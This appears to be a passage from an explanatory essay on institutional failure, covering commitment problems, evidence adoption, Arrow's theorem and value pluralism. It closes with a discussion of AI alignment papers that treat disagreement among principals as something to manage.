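Suppose a country produces 100 units a year and its ruling group takes 60. A reform would raise output to 150 but end the group's rule and leave the group with 20. The citizens could offer to compensate the group.

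| Situation | Total output | Ruling group | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Reform without compensation | 150 | 20 | 130 |
| Reform, and citizens pay 60 a year | 150 | 80 | 70 |

The reform costs the ruling group 40 a year and gains the citizens 90, so any yearly payment between 40 and 90 from the citizens to the rulers would leave both sides better off. The citizens cannot pay in advance, because they have only 40 a year and the gain comes after the reform. After the reform, the old rulers have no way to collect, and the citizens do better each year by keeping the money. The rulers foresee this and expect to end up with 20, so they block the reform and keep their 60. The country misses a net gain of 50 a year even though everyone understands the situation.

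The rulers could instead stay in power and promise to limit what they take. Suppose that output would rise to 150 only if the citizens first made an effort that cost them 30. If the rulers promised to take 70, the citizens would have 80 left, or 50 after the cost of the effort, which is more than their present 40. But after the effort was made, the rulers could take 110, leaving the citizens 40, or 10 after the cost. The citizens expect this and don't make the effort. Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem because rulers cannot bind themselves if they keep power, or bind their successors if they give it up. Courts can enforce contracts between private traders, but they can't hold rulers to their promises, because the party that controls the state also controls the courts.

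This example is both a distributive conflict, because the reform hurts a group that can block it, and a commitment problem, because no one can make that group a binding promise of compensation. Under the removal test, the failure would persist even with perfect know-how but would end if promises were enforceable. The problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that one side has to act first and trust the other.

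An outside enforcer could solve the problem by forcing the citizens to pay their 60 each year. It would have to be stronger than the new government and have no reason to change sides. Within a country, a constitutional court can enforce the payments only if the new government obeys it.

Lasting shared power could also work. For example, the old rulers might keep a veto over the national budget and block all spending until they were paid. The veto has to last as long as the payments do. If it ran out after three years, they would gain 20 a year for three years and then lose 40 a year. In South Africa's transition from apartheid, the negotiators agreed that the main parties would govern together for up to five years and that civil servants would keep their jobs. These guarantees were temporary, but the new constitution also protected property, and independent courts could enforce that protection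 after the coalition ended.

Sometimes the winners from a reform can borrow and pay the losers at once, so only the lender has to trust a promise about the future. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it granted slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending, and borrowed most of it. The owners' many allies in Parliament might otherwise have blocked the law. The enslaved people received nothing, which shows that a binding bargain can make a reform possible and still be unjust.

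### When rulers keep their word

A promise can hold without an enforcer if whoever made it would lose enough by breaking it. Acemoglu models a ruler and citizens who deal with each other every year. In an illustrative example, citizens who work openly produce 100, which leaves them with 50 after subtracting the value of their effort. If they work in ways the ruler cannot tax, they are left with only 20. The ruler can therefore take at most 30 a year without driving them into hidden work. He could instead seize the whole 100 once, but they would then hide their work for good.

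Suppose the ruler values each year's income at a fraction β of the income of the year before. Collecting 30 a year forever is worth 30 / (1 − β) to him. This is at least 100 if β is 0.7 or more, so a reasonably patient ruler will keep his promise. A ruler who might lose power has less reason to wait. Even with a β of 0.9, he will seize everything if his chance of losing power is above about 22 percent a year.

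If the ruler is only slightly too impatient, the citizens can still reach a limited agreement with him. When β is 0.65, they can produce 80, which takes effort equivalent to 32, and pay a tax of 28. The ruler then gains nothing by seizing the 80, because 28 a year is worth exactly as much to him. But the citizens cannot safely produce 100, because the ruler would be too tempted to seize it, so the country stays poorer than it could be. Each citizen would still like to produce a little more, so Acemoglu finds that the agreement may need a tax that discourages extra work, even though economists normally regard such taxes as wasteful.

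Secure rulers do not always govern better. In these figures, the ruler's risk of losing power does not depend on how he behaves, and a random threat of this kind, such as a coup, makes him greedier. Acemoglu also considers citizens who can easily try to remove a ruler after seeing what he takes. The more likely they are to succeed, the more they can safely produce, because the threat of removal for cheating makes the ruler's promises easier to believe.

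### A laboratory test

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested a simpler version of this model on 160 students in Argentina. They paired each student in the role of ruler with one in the role of citizen, although they called them only "player 1" and "player 2". A round went as follows:

1. The citizen promises a payment if the ruler gives up the power to tax.
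2. The ruler either accepts or keeps the power and promises a particular tax.
3. The citizen chooses how hard to work. If the earlier promise turns out not to be binding, the player who made it can choose a new amount.

The two players' combined payoff was 1 if the citizen did no work and 2.5 if he worked as hard as possible. Galiani and colleagues assigned each student to one of four treatments, which differed only in the chance that a promise would be binding. Each student played two practice rounds and then four paid rounds.

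| Binding promises | Predicted combined payoff | Actual combined payoff | Rulers who gave up power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10% |
| Ruler's, one time in four | 1.88 | 1.53 | 4% |
| Ruler's, three times in four | 2.50 | 1.96 | 3% |
| Citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 51% |

As predicted, strong commitment raised the combined payoff by about 30 percent, even when the ruler had to give up power to benefit from it. When rulers gave up power in exchange for a binding promise, the combined payoff was 2.49, almost the maximum. Without binding promises, few rulers gave up power, and those who did received an average of 0.59, although the citizens had promised them 1.62.

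The exact predictions were less accurate. Without binding promises, selfish citizens should not have worked, because the ruler could take everything they earned. Many worked anyway, and some shared their income with rulers who had trusted them. Galiani and colleagues attribute this partly to altruism and a wish to return a favour. A one-in-four chance of enforcement should have helped a good deal but had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that small improvements in commitment may not do much for a real country either, which would be a problem for gradual reform.

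About half of the rulers in the last treatment refused a binding offer. Galiani and colleagues think they may have been punishing greedy citizens, but refusing also seems to have been sensible. The rulers who refused had been offered an average of 0.74 and went on to earn about 1.02, while those who accepted had been offered an average of 1.19. The rulers who refused earned more than the theory predicted because citizens kept working even when a ruler could tax them freely.

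The experiment is good evidence that a lack of commitment can prevent a useful bargain between people who understand the rules. It cannot show how often this happens in politics. Students earned about $22.50 each, and a computer enforced the promises, so there was no risk that the enforcer would change sides.

### Informing Brazilian mayors

If ignorance is the obstacle, officials who learn about a better policy should adopt it. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested this with two experiments in Brazil, where mayors are directly elected and have considerable power over local policy. They worked with a national association of municipalities.

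In one experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for the results of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the results generally moved their estimates towards them, but about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but no more to studies from developing countries than to those from the United States.

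The other experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to get people to pay, according to earlier trials. Another 937 mayors were not invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of the uninvited mayors' municipalities were using such letters. Attending the session raised this figure by about 10 percentage points. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the increase across everyone invited was about 4 points.

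Lack of knowledge was evidently part of the problem for these mayors. The session had no effect on their use of another common policy, financial incentives for paying, which suggests that it did not work just by reminding them about tax collection in general. Mayors who could not stand for re-election responded about as much as the others.

However, a reminder letter is an easy reform to adopt. It costs little, it brings money into the mayor's own budget, and the people who lose by it, late taxpayers, are not an organised group. The experiment therefore cannot show that information would overcome opposition from a group with the power to block a reform. Even with a reform this easy, if the mayors who attended were otherwise like the uninvited group, well over half of them did not send the letters.

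### Improvements that cities tested and dropped

US cities provide a test with even fewer obstacles. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began in the British government, helped city departments test small changes to letters and emails. A typical trial compared a city's standard notice about an unpaid traffic fine with a simpler one. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 of these trials in 30 cities to find out which changes the cities had kept.

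The tested changes were cheap, and they improved the outcome the city wanted, such as the share of people who paid, by an average of 1.9 percentage points from a base of about 15 percent. City staff had helped design them and dealt with legal and political objections before the trials. They also knew the results. Years later, 14 of the 15 who said they remembered a result recalled it correctly. Yet the cities kept the changes in only 27 percent of cases.

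The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities kept a change. They kept 30 percent of the changes with a clear positive result and 25 percent of those that had apparently made things worse. They kept 38 percent of the changes with the largest effects and 17 percent of those with the smallest, but with only 73 trials this difference could be due to chance.

The most important factor was whether the city had already been sending that kind of letter or email before the trial. Cities kept the change in 14 of 21 cases (67 percent) when they had, and in 6 of 52 cases (12 percent) when the trial introduced a new communication. Researchers and behavioural specialists had forecast a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

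DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. When a department already sends a letter every month, someone has the job of sending it, so the new wording goes out without any further decision. A new letter needs someone to take it on after the trial ends, and usually nobody did. In nearly all of these cases the city stopped sending a letter rather than choosing a different one.

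They also checked other explanations. Postage was probably not the reason, because the gap was just as large for online messages. The gap also appeared between departments of the same city, so it did not arise simply because well-run cities were more likely to have existing letters. City employees who were asked what would help most ranked priority from their leaders above money, training and stronger evidence. The researchers estimated that the cities achieved only about a third of the improvement they could have had by keeping every change that worked.

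Evidence from Brazil may offer some support for this account. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed data from Hjort's experiment and found that the information had a larger effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of communication, although they acknowledge that another model could also explain this. Knowledge and routine seem to work together, so it may be pointless to ask which was the real obstacle.

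Inertia is hard to classify with the removal test, because the city staff already knew what worked, agreed on the goal and did not need a binding promise. The problem is still technical in the wide sense, because a better-designed process would solve it. For example, a city could test changes only to letters it already sends, or decide before the trial begins who will send a new one.

### Know-how that nobody has

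The Brazilian mayors lacked knowledge that researchers already had, but for many institutional problems nobody has the necessary knowledge. Richard Nelson raised this point in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). Americans at the time often asked why a country that could land a man on the moon could not give poor children in its cities a decent education. The usual answers were that the government lacked the will or that powerful interests stood in the way. Nelson did not deny this, but he argued that people also knew less about how to educate these children well than about how to reach the moon.

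In his later work Nelson argued that know-how advances unevenly, growing quickly where researchers can test an idea under controlled conditions, get a clear result and put it into a form that works elsewhere. Vaccines fit this description much better than teaching does. American figures are consistent with his argument. Between the early 1970s and 2012, the age-adjusted death rate from heart disease fell by more than half, while the average reading score of 17-year-olds barely changed. The comparison is rough, since younger pupils did improve and more teenagers were staying in school.

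Evidence that an improvement works in one place may not show that it will work in another. In the late 1980s, an experiment in Tennessee found that young children learned more in classes of about 15 than in classes of about 22. In 1996, California began paying schools to cut their classes to 20. The schools suddenly needed thousands more teachers and hired many who were not fully qualified, and evaluators could not find a clear effect on test scores. California officials had read the evidence and acted on it quickly, but the experiment had not tested what would happen when every school in a large state was hiring at once.

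This weakens the conflict view as a general account. If nobody knows how to produce the better result, a powerful group that opposes reform may have nothing to block. It also makes it a little worrying that the Brazilian officials were indifferent to where a study took place. But power also affects what people know how to do, because governments and companies decide which problems researchers get money to study, and the people with the worst schools usually have little influence on that decision.

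### What groups take their interests to be

The worked example assumed that the ruling group knew exactly how much it would lose from the reform. Real groups have to estimate this and can be wrong. The economist Dani Rodrik made this argument in "When Ideas Trump Interests" (2014), pointing out that every explanation of politics based on interests contains assumptions about ideas. A group's interest depends on what its members want (such as wealth, honour or security), how they think the economy works, and what they believe they can do.

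A 1991 paper by Raquel Fernandez and Rodrik shows how uncertainty alone can block a good reform. Suppose five people vote on a reform, and two of them know they will gain 5 each. Of the other three, one will gain 5 and two will lose 3 each, but nobody knows who will gain. Each of these three expects to lose a third of a unit on average, so they vote against it. The reform fails by three votes to two, although it would benefit three of the five and produce a net gain of 9. If a government forced it through, a majority would vote to keep it. Fernandez and Rodrik thought this helped explain why trade reforms in countries such as South Korea and Turkey became popular with businesses that had first opposed them.

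New ideas can also resolve a conflict through a reform that nobody needs to block. Rodrik's best example is Chinese farming after the late 1970s. Farmers still had to deliver a fixed quota to the state at a low price, but they could sell anything beyond it at the market price. This gave them a reason to grow more, and city workers kept their cheap grain. In the worked example, a similar reform would let the ruling group keep its 60 as a fixed quota and let the citizens keep most of what they produced above 100.

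Rodrik's argument moves some of the conflict cases back towards the design view, because inventing such a scheme takes know-how. However, the scheme leaves the rulers in power, so citizens would have to trust them not to raise the quota later. It also offers nothing to a group that would inevitably lose power through the reform. North Korea's leaders presumably know how China reformed its farms, but they may fear that a more open economy would make it harder for them to stay in power, and no quota would remove that fear.

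### Can a commitment problem explain every failure?

Critics can object that the conflict view is too easy to apply, because whenever a good reform fails, someone can say afterwards that the winners could not make a binding promise to the losers. Acemoglu partly accepts this, and writes that without a specific mechanism, theories of conflict are "more like a residual group", a label for whatever the other explanations do not cover.

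Holcombe (2018) argues in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government* that Acemoglu misunderstands the Coase theorem. In Holcombe's reading, the theorem shows that whenever people fail to put resources to their best use, transaction costs must be the reason. Legislators, lobbyists and business leaders can bargain with each other easily, but most citizens cannot take part, so the resulting policies suit those who bargain. This is a plausible description of politics, but if "transaction costs" covers everything that can prevent a bargain, no failure could count against the theory.

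Different obstacles can stop the same bargain, and they need different remedies. In Holcombe's account, the citizens are too numerous to organise, so they never make the ruling group an offer, and an enforcer would have no promise to enforce. The ruling group might also exaggerate its losses to get more compensation, a problem of private information that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied. Another obstacle is that a bargain between some parties can harm others. *Politics with(out) Coase* (2012) finds that this is almost unavoidable when politicians bargain over many issues at once, and that voting on each issue separately can reduce it.

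Anyone who claims that the inability to make binding promises blocked a reform should identify a group that would have lost by the reform and had the power to block it. They should also show that the winners would have gained enough to compensate that group, and explain why the winners could not pay at once. Finally, they should show that the two sides were able to negotiate, so that a binding promise would have produced a deal.

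Some failures plainly do not meet these conditions. Nobody in the American cities lost anything from a clearer letter, so there was nobody to compensate and no promise to break. The law that let DuPont keep what it knew about PFOA to itself is a less obvious case. Manufacturers did stand to lose from a stricter law, and they had influence over Congress. But they could still have enforced a bargain after it passed, by taking the government to court. The public's lack of information and organisation is a better explanation than a commitment problem.

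The conflict view is more convincing when it makes predictions. It implies that reforms that leave rulers' power intact should pass more easily than equally valuable reforms that end it, and that a new way to make promises binding should lead to bargains that were impossible before. The laboratory experiment confirmed the second prediction, at least where commitment was strong.

England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 is a less tidy test of the same prediction. Galiani and colleagues recall Douglass North and Barry Weingast's famous argument about it. Before the revolution, the king struggled to borrow because nobody could make him repay, and he raised money in wasteful ways such as selling monopolies. The revolution gave Parliament much more control over his spending and made judges independent of him. If the obstacle had been the king's inability to commit to repaying, lenders should then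 have been willing to lend more, and at lower interest rates. Government debt did rise, from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, although the government was also fighting an expensive war. But Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that the interest rates it paid stayed high for decades. Either lenders took a generation to trust the new arrangement, or the revolution contributed less to the growth in lending than North and Weingast believed.

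## Disagreement about values

An institution can disappoint most of the people it serves even if it knows what works and courts enforce every bargain. A court that held rulers and citizens to their promises would remove the obstacle Acemoglu describes, but it could not make people want the same things. If informed people rank the possible outcomes differently, the institution may have no single goal to serve, and someone will have grounds for calling it misaligned whatever it does.

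### A majority vote that goes in circles

Suppose a town owns a mountain valley and has to choose between keeping it wild, building a few cabins and building a large ski resort. The residents belong to three groups of equal size, and everyone knows what each option would cost and how many people it would employ.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers | Wild valley | Cabins | Resort |
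| Families | Cabins | Resort | Wild valley |
| Job seekers | Resort | Wild valley | Cabins |

The walkers want as little building as possible. The families want somewhere cheap to stay and would rather have a resort than nothing. The job seekers want the resort, but think a few cabins would spoil the valley and employ hardly anyone.

The council asks residents to vote on the options in pairs. Walkers and job seekers prefer the wild valley to the cabins, walkers and families prefer the cabins to the resort, and families and job seekers prefer the resort to the wild valley. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences go in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785.

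Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the first vote is between the wild valley and the cabins, the wild valley wins and then loses to the resort. If the first vote is between the cabins and the resort, the cabins win and then lose to the wild valley. If the first vote is between the resort and the wild valley, the resort wins and then loses to the cabins.

Whatever the council chooses, there is another option that two thirds of the residents would prefer. This is not a coordination failure, because no switch from one option to another would please all three groups. The residents already know the facts, so more information would not help either.

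### Arrow's theorem

The fault might lie in majority voting, in which case a better procedure would remove it. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty is much more general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version. Each of a fixed, finite number of people ranks a fixed set of options from best to worst, with ties allowed. A procedure then turns these rankings into a ranking for the group. Arrow asked for five things:

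- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

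Arrow's theorem is that with more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

The valley example helps explain the proof. A set of people is decisive if the town ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does, even if everyone else disagrees. By the weak Pareto condition, the whole town is decisive. Any decisive set with at least two members can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part has the walkers' ranking, the second has the families', and everyone outside the set has the job seekers'.

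Both parts prefer the cabins to the resort, so the town must as well. If the town ranks the wild valley above the resort, the first part has prevailed against everyone else, because only it wants that ranking. Otherwise the town ranks the resort at least as high as the wild valley, so it must rank the cabins above the wild valley. Only the second part wants that, so the second part has prevailed. Independence means that the winning part's success cannot depend on what anyone thinks of the third option, and a further step in the proof extends that success from one pair of options to every pair. One of the two parts is therefore decisive by itself. Repeated splitting ends with a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

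### Ways around the theorem

Arrow proved that no procedure can meet his five conditions for every possible pattern of preferences. He did not prove that people really disagree, that most votes produce cyclical results, or that every compromise is arbitrary. The political scientist William Riker therefore overstated the theorem's implications when he argued in 1982 that it makes the idea of government by the will of the people meaningless. The theorem also does not address whether voters will be honest, which is the subject of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result. With only two options, majority rule meets all five conditions.

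Many writers would give up independence. The Borda count, for example, violates it by giving each option points for its place in each person's ranking. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. Independence would rule out this apparent defect, but the political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that it also excludes plainly relevant facts. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would forbid a ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush from taking account of how voters ranked them against Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot.

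In the valley, the Borda count gives all three options the same score. A three-way tie is a ranking that satisfies the social ordering condition, but the council still has to decide.

Voters could also grade each option, say from "excellent" to "terrible", instead of only ranking them. The group can then rank the options by their median grade. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that his framework had left this possibility out. It works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards may differ widely, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

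The most ambitious approach is to take into account how strongly people feel. The table shows how much each group benefits from each option, and the figures are consistent with each group's ranking.

| Option | Walkers | Families | Job seekers | Total | Total if the job seekers' figures are doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild valley | 10 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Cabins | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
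| Resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The cycle disappears, and the cabins rank first. But if the job seekers care twice as much about everything as the first figures imply, the resort wins easily. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless the measurements are also comparable between people.

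Money is the usual way to make them comparable. If the figures are thousands of dollars that each group would pay, and a court can enforce any deal, the Coase theorem predicts that the groups would agree on the cabins and compensate the job seekers. However, how much people would pay depends on their wealth as well as on what they care about. The doubled figures could describe job seekers with the same feelings and twice the income. A planner who wanted to correct for this would have to decide how much a dollar matters to a rich person compared with a poor one, and people disagree about that too.

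### How often majorities go in circles

The circle also disappears if the job seekers put the cabins second. The families and job seekers then vote for the cabins over the wild valley, and the walkers and families vote for the cabins over the resort, so the cabins win both votes. Everyone's preferences now fit a line from no building to a lot of building. Each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences never produce a circle, and the middle voter's favourite wins.

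By contrast, the original preferences do not fit any line, as Morreau (2014) observes of Condorcet's example in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. If three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences can rank the middle one last. But in the original table each option is somebody's last choice, so none can be in the middle.

Circles seem to be uncommon in practice. If there were three options and every ranking were equally likely, three voters would produce a circle in 1 of every 18 cases, and a very large electorate would produce one in about 9 percent of cases. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey of studies covering 265 elections found circles in 25 of them, also about 9 percent, but this is probably too high because researchers are more likely to write about a paradox than about its absence. Researchers also often have to guess voters' full rankings, since most ballots do not record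 them. Circles occasionally turn up where ballots do record them, as happened among the three leading candidates for a Minneapolis city council seat in 2021.

This is a good reply to Riker, but a much weaker one to the claim that people want different things. A 51 to 49 vote between two options cannot produce a cycle, but it still leaves nearly half the voters with a result they did not want. Some issues also cannot be described by a single line. If the town has to decide both how much to build and who should pay, preferences vary along two dimensions. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that majority rule then usually has no stable winner, and that someone who controls the order of votes can lead the voters to almost any result.

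### Agreement about the disagreement

Discussion might bring people closer to ordering the options along a single line without making them agree. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with nine Deliberative Polls in the United States, Britain and Australia. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants then spend a weekend talking in small groups and questioning experts, and answer the same questions again at the end.

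The polls covered 13 issues. In Texas, for instance, participants ranked ways of meeting demand for electricity, such as coal, natural gas, wind or solar power, and conservation. Someone who starts with no clear picture may come to see these options as ordered from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. People who share this ordering can still disagree about which option is best.

List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were consistent with placing the options along a single line. After deliberation, this share rose by about 10 percentage points on average, and from about 49 to 63 percent on seven issues that had received little public attention. The average rise was 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 among those who knew less, so the change probably came partly from learning and not just from copying politicians. Yet people's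 first choices became more concentrated on only four of the 13 issues. Participants often understood their disagreement better even as they disagreed more about which option was best.

On the three most prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy, the share of people who fit a single line did not increase on average. List and colleagues think that people had already discussed these issues before the polls, and the starting share was indeed higher, at 75 percent. But with three options and no ties, at least two thirds of people always fit some line, so 75 percent is not very high. The evidence is therefore weakest for prominent issues, where conflict over values is likely to be greatest.

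Critics of this approach argue that agreeing on a common scale can be nearly as hard as agreeing on an answer. In a dispute about abortion, one side may see a question about killing and the other a question about a woman's control over her body. If they adopted either description as the common scale, one side would already have conceded a good deal.

### Three judges and two premises

A group can also fail to form a coherent view when its members judge whether statements are true. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes damages. They all accept that he owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

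| Judge | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars noticed the problem in the 1980s, and philosophers now call it the discursive dilemma. List (2012) describes it as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox.

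Christian List and Philip Pettit turned the example into a theorem in 2002. Suppose a group has to judge two independent statements and the claim that both are true. No procedure can at once accept every consistent set of individual judgements, always give a complete and consistent answer, treat all members alike and use the same method for every statement. As Mongin (2018) recounts in *Judgment Aggregation*, this was the first of many such results.

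A court can avoid this problem by choosing which votes count. The builder pays if the court votes on the premises and works out the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. Both methods are workable, and the judges' opinions do not determine which one is right.

The three judges agree about the law and differ only about the case, so their difficulty doesn't come from values and better evidence might resolve it. A legislature can have the same difficulty because its members want different things. Suppose one member wants more public spending paid for by higher taxes, another wants more spending paid for by borrowing, and a third wants no new spending, taxes or borrowing. Majorities then favour more spending, oppose higher taxes and oppose more borrowing. An agency given these instructions will fail to carry out at least one of them, however competent its staff, and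 the failure may look like bad management from outside.

### Berlin and Rawls

These formal results take people's preferences as given. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a reason why even one thoughtful person may lack a complete ranking. In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", he argued that the ultimate things people value, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy, can conflict, and that there is no single measure for deciding how much of one to give up for another. A society that gives people more liberty to pass on their wealth will have less equality between their children, and on Berlin's view this is a real loss even if the society chose well.

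This is value pluralism, as distinct from the plain fact that people disagree, so divided votes are poor evidence for it.

The two are formally linked, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts to apply Arrow's theorem to a single mind, with values in the place of voters. If liberty, equality and mercy each rank the options differently, someone who always prefers what most of her values favour may end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The philosopher Susan Hurley replied that the theorem does not carry over, because a moral value, unlike a voter, can rank given options in only one way. A procedure for weighing values therefore need not handle every possible combination of rankings.

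Utilitarians reject Berlin's thesis and hold that all values matter to the extent that they contribute to well-being. Institutions sometimes act as though utilitarians were right. The body that assesses medicines for the NHS in England, for example, measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year in full health. A common scale is therefore possible in practice, but people disagree about whether to use it. In 2010 the US Congress barred Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from using such a measure as a threshold for what it covers. Critics had long complained that the measure undervalues the lives of disabled people.

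In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American political philosopher John Rawls gave several ordinary reasons why intelligent people who argue in good faith keep disagreeing about how to live. The evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague in some cases, and people interpret them based on their own experiences, which vary greatly in a modern society. There are often serious considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every good way of life. Rawls took no position on whether Berlin was right, but he concluded that lasting disagreement is the normal result of free institutions and that only the oppressive use of state power could end it.

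Rawls thought that common institutions were possible despite this. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist might each support freedom of worship for their own reasons, and he hoped that they could support a whole conception of political justice in the same way. Jeremy Waldron objects that people disagree about justice for the same reasons that they disagree about religion. The reasons Rawls gave for religious disagreement apply just as well to disputes about taxation or the rights of prisoners. Freedom of worship is a favourable example for Rawls because Europeans had already fought over it for generations.

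### Wicked problems

In their 1973 paper "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning", the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with the "wicked" problems of social policy. A mathematician knows what the problem is and can tell when she has solved it. Planners can trace urban poverty to low wages, poor schools, bad health or discrimination, and each explanation points to a different remedy. They stop when time or money runs out, and the people affected judge the result as better or worse according to their own interests and values.

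Rittel and Webber listed ten such features and concluded that expertise alone cannot settle what a plan should achieve. Their argument is persuasive against the planners it was aimed at, who hoped to apply the methods of the space programme to cities. But several of the ten features have little to do with values. A city cannot build a motorway as an experiment and then remove every trace of it, and the motorway's effects may take decades to appear. These obstacles to learning would remain even if everyone had the same aims, and pilot schemes or better forecasts can reduce them.

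Later critics have also objected to the sharp division between wicked and tame problems. Vaccination looks like a tame problem until some parents refuse it, and much road safety work is routine engineering. Calling a whole policy area wicked can give officials an excuse for neglecting the parts they know how to fix.

### Managing disagreement instead of ending it

Two recent works on artificial intelligence build on these older arguments. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information and were free from bias. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence and think much research on AI alignment depends on it. They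 compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to obtain a different but consistent geometry.

The paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt of many colours. Without the axiom, disagreement is normal and the task is to keep it from becoming destructive. On this account, practical devices such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a society together. People need not share the values behind a rule to follow it. A litigant may accept a judgment he dislikes because he thinks the procedure was proper, because the police would enforce it, or out of habit.

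Leibo and colleagues point out that disagreements have survived better education and more information. This is weaker evidence against the axiom than it seems, because the axiom concerns ideal conditions that nobody has ever met. Some moral disagreements have also narrowed a great deal. Slavery, for example, had many respectable defenders two centuries ago and has almost none today. For designing institutions, though, it is enough that disagreements persist in practice, because a town council has to act this year and can't wait for a convergence that would require unlimited time.

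Leibo and colleagues go too far when they largely give up the distinction between fact and opinion because, they argue, standards of evidence are themselves cultural. Whether PFOA was in the drinking water in West Virginia did not depend on local standards of evidence, and the neighbours needed to know. Leibo and colleagues still separate disputes that information could resolve from those that arise from incompatible values, and a designer needs that distinction.

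LaCroix also thinks misalignment is something to manage. He traces it to three sources: a badly specified objective, unequal information, and principals who want different things. Progress on one can make another worse. For example, an institution that consults more groups may find it harder to state a clear objective. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to talk of "solving" alignment, and would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

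LaCroix supports this by arguing that as more people count as principals, they share fewer preferences, until nothing specific is left. That is true of complete rankings, but people with very different rankings can still agree about particular comparisons. Every group in the valley might prefer any of the three options to a landfill site. An institution that ignored such a shared preference would be misaligned with all its principals, and this limited agreement is enough to show that many real institutions are misaligned.

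Perhaps people who cannot agree on results could agree on a fair procedure for reaching them. LaCroix accepts that this would help with conflict between principals, but argues that it would not fix poor measures or hidden information. He also doubts that any real procedure would be entirely fair, since some participants always have more power and expertise than others.

### Separate rules for separate places

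Sometimes people do not need a common decision. Suppose two towns each have 100 adults. In one, 70 want shops to open on Sundays and 30 want them to close. In the other, the numbers are reversed. A single rule for both towns would satisfy 100 of the 200 people, whichever rule was chosen, while separate rules would satisfy 140. If the 30 people in each minority moved to the other town, everyone would be satisfied without anyone having to decide whether opening or closing is better. The economist Charles Tiebout developed this idea in a 1956 theory of local government.

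Leibo and colleagues propose something similar for AI systems. Different communities would shape the behaviour of the systems they use, and many overlapping authorities would share control over those systems.

The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 shows both the appeal and the limits of separation. It let the princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own territories, and it let subjects who objected leave. This helped to prevent a general religious war in Germany for about 60 years. However, those who left had to give up their homes and livelihoods, and the settlement did not cover Calvinists, whose numbers were growing. The Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, was far worse than the fighting that the settlement had ended.

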